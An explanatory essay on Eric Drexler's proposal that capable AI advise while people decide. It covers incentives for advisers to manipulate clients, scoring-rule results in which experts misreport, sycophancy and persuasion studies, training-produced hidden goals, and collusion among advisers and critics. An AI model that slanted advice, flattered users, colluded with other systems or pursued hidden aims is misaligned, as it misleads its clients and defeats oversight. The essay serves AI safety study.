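# Eric Drexler's case for strategic advice from AI without AI agents

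## What Drexler proposed: AI advises and people decide

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has proposed using very capable AI for high-level planning while people make the decisions. Given a problem, an AI system would propose several detailed plans and explain the expected costs, benefits and risks of each. A person would then choose one or none. Drexler described this approach in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford.

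### Origin and terms

The report began as Google Docs that Drexler released between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in reply to discussions among AI safety researchers. The institute published the collection in January 2019. Drexler notes in the preface that the sections overlap and that he made only a modest effort to make their terminology consistent. Because of this history, readers have to piece together the advisory proposal from separate sections on advice, engineering design, human approval and competition.

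Many of those discussions took their picture of advanced AI from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In that picture, a single AI system improves its own design until it far exceeds human abilities, then plans and acts in the world to achieve a goal. Such a system would have reason to preserve itself and gather resources, because both help achieve almost any open-ended goal. Researchers call these convergent instrumental goals. People would have nothing comparable to help them deal with the system.

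Drexler started from existing AI systems, which research groups build to perform tasks. Research itself consists of tasks that AI can take over piece by piece. His basic unit is the AI service, a system that delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. His standard example is machine translation. A translation system might draw on deep knowledge of chemistry, history and human motives, but it only turns one text into another and then stops. Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS, is his name for general intelligence in the form of a growing collection of such services, including services that develop new ones. No single system has to do everything, because the development services can build a new service when a new task comes up.

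An agent chooses and takes actions over time to bring about outcomes in the world. There is no sharp line between agents and other systems. Asked about this at a London conference in 2018, Drexler said he was inclined to call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals and also plans and interacts with the world. By that definition, a self-driving car is an agent as well as a useful service. Drexler mainly criticizes a narrower kind of agent, one that is unified, modifies itself and has open-ended goals.

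An oracle, in Bostrom's usage, is an AI that only answers questions. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, it could be either a tool with nothing agent-like about it or a rational agent that can act only through its answers. Such an agent could still use its answers to pursue its goals, and Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), found considerable difficulties in controlling even an AI that only answers questions. Drexler's "advisory oracle", or advisory service, is a question-answering system that proposes and explains courses of action but does not carry them out.

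Drexler accepts Bostrom's argument that nobody could safely give a self-improving, general-purpose agent a broad goal. He also expects CAIS to make such agents easier to build, since services that can build any AI system can build these agents too. But he denies that anyone needs them. In his slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he contrasted the agent-centred view, in which autonomous general AI is "uniquely valuable", with his own, in which it is "needlessly risky".

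### The design service

Drexler's most detailed example is engineering design, which he chose partly because it looks dangerous. A good design system needs a detailed model of the world, skill at planning and the ability to communicate fluently with people. In Bostrom's account, these traits could let an oracle recruit people as unwitting tools. Drexler still expects great demand for systems with all three, so he examines what design work involves.

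Suppose a port city wants protection against floods. The city is the client, meaning the person or body that asks for advice and decides what to do. A conversational interface turns what the city's officials say, along with sketches and references to earlier projects, into an informal description of what they want. A layer below turns this into a technical specification that covers how high a surge the defences must withstand, how much the city can spend and which channels must stay open to ships. The system also translates in the other direction, so it can ask the client questions, show what a requirement would imply and let the client change it.

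The system then drafts a candidate design, simulates it, scores it against the objectives and constraints, and tries again. The constraints include ones that no client would think to write down, such as not flooding the next town along the coast. Useful designs go into a shared library for later work to build on. Before anybody builds anything, AI helps screen the surviving candidates further and compare them with rival designs. Experience with the finished works informs later designs.

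Human engineers organise design work in much the same way. Drexler takes this as an answer to the objection that his scheme is more complicated than a single general agent. An agent that could design flood defences would have to do all the same tasks, and combining them in one opaque system would hide the complexity without reducing it. Separating the tasks also lets people check what each component is for, and no component is assigned to improve itself or steer the world toward a preferred state. However, knowing a very powerful component's assigned task does not establish how it will behave.

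Drexler's proposal separates roles, which need not be filled by different kinds of machine. In a later essay on what he calls open agencies, he points out that large, arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of them.

Drexler argues that design work needs human involvement, though debates about AI often treat oversight as a brake that careful developers accept and reckless ones skip. A flood barrier, for example, is good only if it gives the city what it wants, and no simulation of water will reveal that. A system needs the client's answers and reactions to drafts to complete the design. Drexler accepts that waiting for people could slow each cycle of basic research on algorithms, and there he would have them set objectives and monitor from outside the loop. His argument about design is persuasive where the client's wishes are complicated and there is time to ask about them, but weaker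 where the aim is obvious and a rival is moving quickly. He also doesn't think oversight is enough by itself, because systems that give people what they think they want can still do great harm.

### Predicting what people would object to

No client can read thousands of candidate plans, so something has to sort them first. For this, Drexler proposes a predictive model of human approval and disapproval, a machine learning system that takes a description of an action or event and predicts what people would think of it. In his London talk, he said the model would predict whether people care about the result at all and, if they do, whether they widely agree that it is good, widely agree that it is bad, or are strongly divided. Because the model only returns a prediction and has no further goal to pursue, he classes it as an oracle rather than an agent.

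The training material already exists. Drexler draws on computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that almost everything ever written is about people doing things and other people having opinions about it. This includes news, novels, advice columns, court records, sitcoms and moral philosophy. Developers could add difficult cases from contests in which members of the public try to fool the model. Current language models learn from much of the same material and can already make predictions of this kind.

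During design, the model would flag considerations that the client forgot to mention, include standard features by default and drop plans whose predictable side effects people would find intolerable. Drexler expects the model to predict whether people will care about a feature of a plan more reliably than whether they will like it. If the model predicts that they will care but cannot predict whether they will like it, the system should consult a person.

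This screen can miss a lot, because the model predicts only how people would react to an event as described to it. If nobody foresees that the barrier will silt up the harbour, the description will omit it and the model won't predict any objection to it. Drexler claims only that the screen would catch plans with objectionable intended effects, such as protecting the city by flooding its poorest district.

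Drexler himself raises a more serious difficulty for strategic advice. He writes that criteria for approval may be fairly simple for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. Strategy consists largely of such tasks. A model of approval might reject outrageous strategic plans and still have no sound way to rank the respectable ones.

### The option menu

Drexler would leave that ranking to the client. The system returns an option menu, which is a set of proposals with their expected costs, benefits and risks. No proposal on the menu is worse than another on every count. Suppose the search for flood defences ends with three plans, and their costs and benefits are measured in the same units of money.

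| Plan | Cost | Benefit | Risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50 | 5% |
| B | 20 | 80 | 10% |
| C | 25 | 75 | 12% |

B costs less than C, brings more and fails less often. B is therefore better for the city however it weighs these three measures, and the system can drop C without knowing the weights. Economists call a plan Pareto-optimal if no other plan beats it in this way. A and B are both Pareto-optimal, because A costs less and fails less often, while B brings more.

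The choice between A and B depends on how bad a failure would be. Suppose a failure wipes out the benefit and causes a further loss, L. The expected net value of A is then 0.95 × 50 − 10 − 0.05L, or 37.5 − 0.05L, and that of B is 0.90 × 80 − 20 − 0.10L, or 52 − 0.10L. B is ahead until L reaches 290, after which A is ahead. (C comes to 41 − 0.12L and trails B whatever the loss.) If failure means that people drown, the system can't look up a value for L.

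A system that picked the best plan by itself would first need a value for L and for every other such trade-off. It would need what decision theory calls a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a single number. Much of the worry about superintelligent agents concerns what happens when a powerful system pursues a slightly wrong function. Drexler observes that human preferences may not reduce to any known or consistent function. A system that only builds a menu of options needs to know just which direction is better on each count, and the client makes the trade-offs by choosing from the menu. In London, Drexler gave a deliberately uncomfortable example, in which a military leader tells the system "don't guess" and asks for options that strike different balances between effect on the enemy, civilian deaths and international opinion.

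The system still contains some value judgements, because somebody has to decide which criteria go into the table. If C were the only plan that spared an old neighbourhood, and the table had no column for neighbourhoods, the system would discard C and the client would never know. Adding columns would help, but fewer plans would then lose on every column, and the system would have to choose which of the many remaining plans to show. A plan can also meet every stated objective in a way that nobody wanted, which Bostrom called perverse instantiation. Drexler grants that the menu format doesn't protect against this. The protection has to come from the quality of the options and their assessment, and for that he refers back to the model of human approval.

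Oversight continues after the client chooses a plan. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on his later essays, Drexler compares the arrangement to how institutions manage large projects. Planners offer alternatives, decision-makers choose, separate units carry out tasks with fixed scopes and budgets, and monitoring leads to revised plans. AI could work in each of these roles, while people would choose among plans with advice from AI systems that point out problems and clarify trade-offs.

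### Advice as a defence against dangerous agents

Drexler expects AI agents to be possible, and he thinks advisory services could help contain them. In Bostrom's scenario, a dangerous agent appears when nobody else has comparable abilities. Drexler thinks that broad AI services will come first, or readily could, because AI research advances by automating many separate technical tasks, without needing to combine them in one agent. Governments facing a hostile agent would then have very capable AI advisers. They could use these advisers to look for threats and compare defences ahead of time, and they could give their security systems far more resources for analysis, intelligence gathering and action than the agent had. No one would then have what Bostrom calls superpowers, which depend on a radical advantage over everyone else.

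The weak point of this defence is timing, because the services that advise the defenders could also build the agent, and somebody might ask for one as soon as that became possible. The defence needs the services to arrive some time before the agent, and the people who control them to use that time well. In the open-agency essay, Drexler writes that threat models must include dangerous agents, whether autonomous or directed by humans, and that making their goals impossible to achieve may take human coordination that is hard to reach.

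The advice is worth having, in defence or anywhere else, only if three claims are true. The first is that a system can give the best available advice without manipulating the client into taking it. The second is that a system can plan at a superhuman level without being an agent with its own aims. The third is that leaders who face strong competitors can use such advice without handing their strategic decisions over to AI.

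## Can advice be optimised without being optimised to persuade?

In Section 25 of the Future of Humanity Institute report, Drexler argues that the danger of manipulation depends on how developers score advice, and that they can choose a score that does not reward an adviser for manipulation. He does not claim the argument is new, but his whole proposal rests on it.

### The argument from conditional value

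Researchers develop techniques, developers use them to build an advisory service, and the service produces advice for a particular client. Each stage selects whatever does best on some measure of performance, so someone has to choose the measure for advice.

One option is to optimise advice for its results in the world. Suppose a client would get a value V by following a plan and V₀ by carrying on as before, and accepts the plan with probability p. The expected result is pV + (1 − p)V₀, and results-optimised advice is chosen to make this as large as possible. This equals V₀ + p(V − V₀), so whenever the plan beats the status quo, a higher p means a higher score. Drexler expects that a very capable adviser optimised this way would, at a minimum, distort its assessments of costs, benefits and risks to get fallible clients to accept the plan it rates best. Such an adviser would be acting on the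 world through its clients, so all the usual worries about agents would apply to it.

The alternative is conditionally optimised advice, which is chosen only for V, the expected value of the outcome if the client follows it. Drexler's premise is that V does not depend on how likely the action was. A flood barrier holds back the same amount of water whether the council was 40% or 90% likely to approve it. An adviser therefore cannot score better on V by persuading the council to approve the barrier.

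In this illustration, whose numbers are not Drexler's, the plan is worth 100 and the status quo 20. Clients accept the plan 40% of the time after an honest account and 90% of the time after a slanted one.

| Account of the plan | Chance of acceptance | Score for results | Score conditional on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 40% | 52 | 100 |
| Slanted | 90% | 92 | 100 |

The two measures can also favour different plans. Suppose a blander plan is worth 70, and 90% of clients would accept it after an honest account. It would score 65 for results, compared with 52 for the better plan described just as honestly. A results-optimised adviser that never lied would therefore still propose the blander plan, whereas a conditionally optimised adviser would propose the better one, which six in ten clients would turn down.

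If developers don't reward the adviser for convincing clients, they also don't reward it for explaining things well, which is a real drawback. Drexler wants the service to explain its proposals, so developers would have to reward clear explanation separately. If they measured it by how many clients accept the proposals, they would be rewarding persuasion again. They might instead check whether clients can answer questions about the plan correctly.

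The conditional score doesn't penalise manipulation either, since both accounts in the table get 100. A system could learn slanted ways of writing for other reasons. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that language models may imitate the manipulation in novels and other training text. Drexler writes that only the system's competence would limit the quality of its assessments. That would be true only if developers also rewarded accuracy, which the conditional score doesn't do by itself.

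### When the value depends on the advice

In the formula, V is the value a client would get if someone assigned them the plan. Developers usually have records only of clients who chose to follow it, and the average value for those clients can be quite different.

Suppose half of all clients would get 100 from a plan and the other half would get 20. If everybody accepts, the average is 60. Now the adviser changes its wording in a way that puts off the clients who would get 20. The average among those who accept rises to 100, although the plan is the same. If the clients who turned it down get nothing without it, the average over all clients has fallen from 60 to 50. (If they would have got 50 without the plan, the discouraging words did them a favour, but the score is 100 either way.)

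A system trained on the outcomes of clients who accepted past advice could therefore learn to influence who accepts, which the conditional measure was supposed to make pointless. Drexler's premise still holds if V means the value under assignment. Researchers can measure that with a randomised trial when there are many similar clients. Nobody can run such trials on a country's foreign policy, so developers would have to rely on simulation and judgement for strategic advice.

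Advice can also change how a plan turns out. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives examples of forecasts that affect their own outcomes, such as an inflation forecast that changes inflation by changing what consumers do. Asking for a separate forecast for each possible decision removes this effect if the forecast affects the world only through the decision, but often it has other effects too. Suppose a frank account of a plan leads to a result of 100, while an exaggerated account leads to 110 because it makes the staff more confident. The exaggerated account then scores higher on the conditional measure, even if both accounts have the same chance of acceptance.

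Drexler's premise concerns the probability of the action and does not cover how the wording of the advice affects the reader. Developers could avoid some of this problem by scoring the plan before any system explains it, then having a separate component write the explanation, with a score that does not depend on the result.

### Scoring forecasts for plans that nobody tries

To reward accurate assessments, developers have to compare them with what happens. Proper scoring rules solve this problem for weather forecasts by giving forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. When forecasts guide a choice, however, the client sees only the outcome of the option chosen. Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that nobody can check the forecasts for the other options, and that this can make some choices more valuable to the expert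 than others.

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 how an expert could exploit the gap. In their example, which Hudson retells, one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. The expert's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it reports honestly, the client takes the better action and the expert's expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the better action has only a 20% chance of success, the client takes the worse one. The expert's honest forecast for that action scores −0.56 on average, because the outcome is easier to predict. The client's chance of success has halved, and the lie goes undetected because nobody tries the better action.

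Their general result is an impossibility theorem about a single expert advising a client who always takes the action that looks best. If a scoring rule treats all outcomes symmetrically, regardless of which ones the client prefers, it cannot ensure that the expert always does best by describing the client's preferred action truthfully and letting the client take it.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) proved in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that to give experts a strict incentive to be honest about every action, the client must choose at random and leave every action some chance, however bad it looks. No city would accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of building the worst barrier on its list to keep its forecasters honest. But they also showed that, for a broad class of preferences, a client who asks a single expert only for a recommendation can get an honest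 one without choosing at random.

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved in *Decision Scoring Rules* that a reward produces honest recommendations only if it amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the client's project, which pay in proportion to the client's utility. An expert with shares does best by recommending the best action. If the client offers shares at a range of prices, the number the expert buys also reveals how much utility it expects. The reward cannot strictly favour honesty about anything else concerning the outcome of the recommended action, such as the probability of a disaster. If the client paid extra for accurate reports of such details, the expert would have an incentive to recommend plans with predictable outcomes over better ones.

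This is awkward for Drexler, because a client would want an option menu to state the risk of disaster. The shares can also reward persuasion. Oesterheld and Conitzer rule this out by assuming that the client always follows the recommendation. If the client might refuse, an expert with shares earns an amount proportional to pV + (1 − p)V₀, where p is the chance that the client accepts, and V and V₀ are the expected values of accepting and refusing. The expert can then earn more by slanting its account to raise p. The client would also have to put a number on every outcome, which the menu was meant to avoid.

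The theorems limit how much honesty developers can guarantee by scoring outcomes alone, but they don't prove that AI advisers will lie. They describe an expert that chooses its report to improve its own score, including by influencing the client's decision. A model that learns to predict the outcomes of past decisions had no influence over those decisions, so training does not directly reward it for steering them. Hudson lists ways the behaviour could arise anyway. For example, a model might search through possible predictions for the one with the best expected score, or economic competition might select for systems that behave as if they did this.

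The problem disappears when the uncertain fact does not depend on the decision. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a score that rates a recommendation against an external outcome, whether or not the client follows the recommendation. The height of the next storm surge is such an outcome, because the city will observe it whatever it builds. But the city can observe a barrier's effect on the harbour only if it builds the barrier. Strategic questions tend to be like the question of the barrier's effect, because so many of them concern how other people will respond to what the client does.

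As another remedy, Hudson proposes scoring two or more predictors against each other. Each earns its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. If a predictor steers the client toward a more predictable plan, the others find that plan easier to predict too, so the steering gains it nothing. Hudson proves that in equilibrium the client takes the best action and gets an honest forecast for it. In a toy simulated environment, training this way could remove manipulative behaviour that models had already learned. The central proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities, which is demanding for advice on a trade war. Still, the result gives some formal support to Drexler's 2023 remark about the potential value of diverse advisers that do not collude.

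Rival advisers would also help counter steering that requires no false statement. Suppose a system rates two plans at 100 and 60, and a client who sees both picks each of them half the time. If developers score the menu by the rating of the plan the client picks, it scores 80 on average. The system could raise that to 100 by leaving out the plan it rates at 60, and the client would never learn about a plan they might have preferred for good reasons. Scoring each plan separately removes the reward for dropping one, but it doesn't reward a full menu. A competing adviser could offer the missing plan.

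### Competition for appealing advice

Drexler himself warns that even if developers know how to optimise advice for its value to the client, they may find it more profitable to optimise something else. If developers compete, and demand for their systems' output measures their success, the most appealing advice will win and will often be harmful. He compares such advice to news stories that maximise attention and are often false. He expected the leading concern to be people using AI to deceive others for profit and power. In 2023, he wrote that the scenarios in this part of his report had not yet occurred.

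A common method of training chatbots rewards something close to appeal. As *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) describes it, crowd workers mark which of several responses they prefer, developers train a preference model on these choices, and the chatbot then learns to give responses that the preference model scores highly. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model seeks people's approval in unwanted ways. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the new version flattered users. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed the changes had weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

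Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, all by posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models told 51% of the posters that they were not at fault. In a later experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again.

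These were fairly minor conflicts, and the experiment measured what people intended to do, so it is weak evidence of how a minister would react to flattering military advice. But it supports the psychological assumption behind Drexler's warning, because people became surer of themselves, less willing to make amends, and eager for more such advice.

A study of actual use found the same preference. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which users handed over value judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. The most common severe risk was of distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations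 about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the problematic ones got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The researchers could rarely see what users did afterwards, so the risk figures mostly describe what the conversations might lead to.

The distortion Sharma and colleagues found came mainly from agreeing with users' existing beliefs, and seldom from inventing facts. In the earlier example, this is more like proposing the bland plan than lying about the better one. Drexler's remark that his scenario had not yet occurred is therefore out of date for personal advice, but nobody has shown that it has occurred in strategic advice to governments or firms.

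Experiments on political persuasion come closer to the slanted account in the table, because the researchers told the models to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in Britain each talked with one of 19 models about political issues. In one part of the study, open models picked the replies that a reward model predicted would change people's opinions most. This raised their persuasive effect by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points, with no clear effect on persuasion. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt shifted opinions by about 16 points, and nearly 30% of their factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions. The participants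 had not asked for advice, but the results support Drexler's view that the choice of target matters, because systems optimised to persuade became less reliable sources of information.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat elite debaters at changing people's minds and was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. The AI's advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. This is awkward for an advisory service, because long answers full of facts seem to be what persuades people, and the service is valuable partly because it explains a plan's costs, benefits and risks in detail.

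However, an AI that can persuade people does not necessarily do so when they ask it for advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Participants discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, another person or nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but neither changed how much they gave. With about 150 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The contrast with the Save the Children result suggests that a model's instructions matter a great deal, although the two studies also differed in other ways.

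Those instructions come from companies with interests of their own. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that major companies are experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations, after describing chat advertising as a "last resort". A sponsored adviser resembles the expert in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), who gains more from some of the client's decisions than from others and so has an incentive to misreport. In theory, the client can pay the expert enough to make up for decisions the expert would rather the client didn't make. To do the same with a sponsored adviser, the client would have to know who the sponsor is and what it stands to gain.

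A government or a large firm can protect itself better than someone asking a chatbot about a quarrel, because it can commission rival advisers, forbid sponsorship and judge advisers on their records, at least where outcomes are visible. It would still have trouble noticing subtle bias. Users could see that GPT-4o was flattering them, but if a thirty-year flood plan understated a risk, nobody might notice until a flood happened.

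## Can a system plan well without aims of its own?

Even a well-chosen score would not protect a client from an adviser that secretly pursued a goal of its own. Drexler argues that a system can plan extremely well without such a goal. He also argues that a client can get honest advice from a group of systems without having to trust any one of them.

### Bounded tasks

Fear of hidden goals usually rests on Bostrom's argument about convergent instrumental goals, such as surviving and gathering resources. In Section 19 of the Future of Humanity Institute report, Drexler accepts this reasoning but notes Bostrom's condition that the final goal must concern the future. Google's translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating, and a more intelligent version would not need one either.

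Drexler finds support in another of Bostrom's claims, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. People usually cite it to warn that a highly intelligent system could have a terrible goal, but it also allows such a system to have a small one, such as producing a flood plan by five o'clock.

Even a goal with a narrow subject can call for vast resources. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky remarked around 1990 that a system trying to play the best possible game of chess could use every available resource to build chess-playing machinery. So the task also needs limits on time and resources. As an illustration that is not Drexler's, suppose a system has T hours to finish and could spend t of them acquiring extra computers at a cost c. The computers would then improve its result by g in each remaining hour, so acquiring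 them is worthwhile only if g(T − t) is greater than c. With no deadline, nearly any acquisition is worthwhile. If the deadline is an hour away and the computers would take a day to acquire, acquiring them is never worthwhile. A system that could get them within minutes might still gain, which is one reason Drexler would also have the score include the cost of resources and of side effects that people care about.

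Writing a long-term strategy can be a short task. To plan thirty years of flood defence, a system has to predict storms and budgets over that period, but it needs no stake in how those years turn out, provided developers score the plan when they receive it. If they rewarded the system for the actual results decades later, they would be training it to bring about long-term outcomes. But scoring rules that reward honest forecasts need actual results, so developers face a trade-off between checking advice against reality and keeping the task short. Training on old decisions whose results are already known would partly avoid this trade-off.

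Drexler argues in Section 21 that a system can have broad knowledge without broad goals. Google trained a single translation system on twelve language pairs, and researchers found that sentences with the same meaning produced similar internal patterns whatever the language. The system had apparently learned something about meaning, but it still only translated. Nobody had to define translation formally to keep the system to its task, because the training examples, scoring and computing limits defined the task implicitly. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks are like this. Strategic planning seems harder, because a planner has to search through actions people could take, including some that would affect the planner.

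Drexler also expects optimising for efficiency to remove dangerous abilities. He writes in Section 8 that a race car can't carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a speed record. If skills outside the task use computing power, strong optimisation for the task will remove them, along with any planning that doesn't serve the task. Developers can strengthen this effect by scoring systems as if computing cost more than it does.

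Later language models have weakened this part of Drexler's argument. He wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, but companies now sell models that can attempt both tasks, because they can spread the cost of training one broad model over a huge number of uses. Developers could still build small advisers with few other skills, though strategic advice needs more breadth than most tasks.

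### The argument over tool AI

Bostrom feared that an oracle might use its clients to pursue a lasting goal. If Drexler is right about bounded tasks, an adviser need not have such a goal. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the control of advanced AI, had already described dangers that don't depend on the system having one.

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates a route and displays it for the user to follow or ignore. He called this a tool, as opposed to an agent. Yudkowsky replied that the simple English phrase "just make suggestions" is very hard to turn into a program. A superhuman planner would have to work out what its user wants, predict the consequences of actions, search for a good plan and explain it. A mistake in any of these steps could produce a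 harmful plan, which would be just as harmful if people carried it out instead of the AI.

Searching for good plans takes more than a bigger version of Google Maps. Computer scientists needed about thirty years to find a program that could solve any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most twenty moves. A planner that outdid them would have to do original research and write its own programs. Explaining a plan is no easier than finding one. If the planner recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might not be able to check that the protein would fold as predicted. Developers could reward the planner for making plans that people understand, but then its target would include its readers' beliefs, and it could raise its score by influencing them.

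Drexler's design service gives these jobs to separate systems, so that one can catch another's mistakes and none has to judge its own explanation. Separating the jobs doesn't make them easier. Yudkowsky's main conclusion was that an advisory system would need much the same safety expertise as an agent, and Drexler's argument doesn't refute this.

Unlike most routes, a whole conflict can't be planned well in advance, because the right move depends on the opponent's replies. A chess program therefore searches again at every turn. An adviser in a trade war would have to do the same, and a client who always followed its advice would do little more than carry out its decisions. In *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (2025), Drexler answers a related worry by noting that plans can include their own revision. Each consultation can then be a new bounded task, while the lasting goal belongs to the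 client. But in a long conflict, the client would want the system to remember what had happened rather than start afresh each time. Drexler expects such systems to keep knowledge for longer, which he distinguishes from keeping a "self" with a drive to survive.

### How strong each service can be

After several conversations with Drexler, Richard Ngo (2019) wrote in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that the more powerful each service is, the harder it is to make safe, but that less powerful services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

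Ngo doubted that many complex tasks could be split neatly. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. A judgement about a foreign government's intentions seems at least as hard to divide. He also thought that engineers would lose performance by insisting on parts whose roles people can understand, since systems that learn their own internal organisation often do better.

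Something has to coordinate the services. Ngo suspected that a coordinator would need superhuman planning ability and broad knowledge, and would take on tasks of almost any length, because it would have to start complex plans and see them through. If the coordinator had a goal, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the coordinator out of bounded services too, in which case their real disagreement was about how well such a combination could compete.

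An adviser partly avoids this because it doesn't have to manage what happens next. But bounded services can easily combine to form an agent. One service could spend an hour making a plan, another could carry out the next step, and a simple program could run them in turn for years. In Drexler's proposal, a person decides whether to act on the plan, so safety depends on that person continuing to make those decisions.

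Drexler defended modular systems in emails to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, who published parts of the exchange with Drexler's permission. Drexler repeated his argument that a single agent only looks simpler because its complexity is hidden. Shah was not convinced, and expected that for any particular task, modular systems would come first and integrated ones would gradually replace them as data and computing power grew. But he thought it reasonable to predict that even the integrated systems would specialise in bounded tasks and would not search widely for long-term plans, in which case Drexler could be right about goals even if he was wrong about modular systems.

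In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the dilemma more harshly in a dialogue with an imaginary Drexler, warning that the character might misrepresent the real one. Soares expected that dividing AI into services would either lose what is essential to intelligence or leave one service general enough to pose the whole problem of control. Drexler replied that Soares was confusing the services model with Drexler's separate argument about collusion, which places no limit on how intelligent any system can be.

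### Goals that training might produce

When a reader later asked Shah to summarise his exchange with Drexler, Shah wrote that he would still worry about "inner optimizers". Training adjusts a system until it does well on a task, and one way for a system to do well is to contain a search process with a goal of its own. Pursuing that goal happens to produce good results during training but may not do so later. Developers choose the task and the score, but they don't directly choose the goal. Shah did not know what Drexler thought of this worry.

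Soares compares training an AI system to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who invented birth control. He also expects very capable systems to gain many abilities in ways that training doesn't control, much as people gained most of their modern abilities from culture and textbooks. Any limits that training had placed on a system's goals might then fail.

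Drexler's 2025 essay disputes the comparison between AI training and evolution. An animal that dies before reproducing leaves no descendants, so selection shaped animals around survival. Training instead adjusts a model's internal numbers, or parameters, to reduce errors on tasks, and the model's own survival is not part of the score. Developers also discard models and combine them freely. He finds a closer parallel in the breeding of domestic animals, which people selected for usefulness and good temper. He therefore expects AI systems by default to apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role, and not to act on aims of their own. He adds that Bostrom's argument about convergent subgoals applies only to systems that act on final goals, and that a system can reason about goals without acting on them.

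This is a good reason not to expect a system to have a survival instinct just because it is intelligent. It is less relevant to Shah's worry, since training could produce some other long-term goal without ever rewarding survival, and survival would then be useful for reaching that goal. Drexler grants in a footnote that reinforcement learning, imitation of people, design choices and economic pressure could all produce goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour. He calls this "contingent agency" and thinks developers can prevent or correct it more easily than a drive fundamental to the whole system. But that would help the client of a dishonest adviser only if somebody noticed the adviser's goal in time.

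Imitation is a particular concern for advisers that learn from human writing, because much of that writing describes people who want to live, gain power and defeat their enemies. Language models learn to reproduce this pattern when the context calls for it. In a footnote to his 2023 essay on open agencies, Drexler notes that characters simulated by language models had threatened perceived enemies and, after prompts containing stories about AI fighting humans, talked about conquering the world. He concluded that agents built on such models were perhaps not the best starting point for safe AI. At the time, he could still describe the models themselves as generating text when prompted, without seeking goals. Developers have since used reinforcement learning much more to train them on long tasks, which he acknowledges is one way AI systems could acquire goals.

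Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would answer questions by working out which theories best explain the evidence and how likely each answer is. Developers would not train it to please people or to act in the world. It would treat human writing as something to explain rather than copy, so a passage in which somebody longs for power would be evidence about that person. Drexler relies more on the roles that developers give to AI systems, whereas Bengio and colleagues want to remove the sources of unwanted goals from training. The two approaches are compatible, because a Scientist AI could serve as a critic in Drexler's scheme.

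### Checking advisers against one another

In Section 20 of the Future of Humanity Institute report, Drexler supposes that individual advisers may have undesirable goals and give deceptive answers to pursue them. The client could ask other systems to check each answer. The usual objection is that very capable systems would collude to deceive the people relying on these checks. Drexler replies that collusion needs favourable conditions, which a sensible design would remove for practical reasons anyway.

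| | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Design that has this effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Several systems propose competing answers |
| Effect of a defector | Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins it | Any one of several critics can expose a bad answer |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Proposers and critics compete |
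| Decisions | Repeated, with actions visible to all | One-off, with most actions hidden | Fixed systems keep no memory of earlier problems |
| Knowledge | All know the circumstances | Little shared knowledge | Each system gets only what its task requires |

Critics provide much of the protection against misleading plans. If five critics each let through one misleading plan in five, and their failures were independent, all five would let the same plan through only about once in 3,000 cases. (These numbers are not Drexler's.) Drexler concludes that adding more untrustworthy systems can make the group safer.

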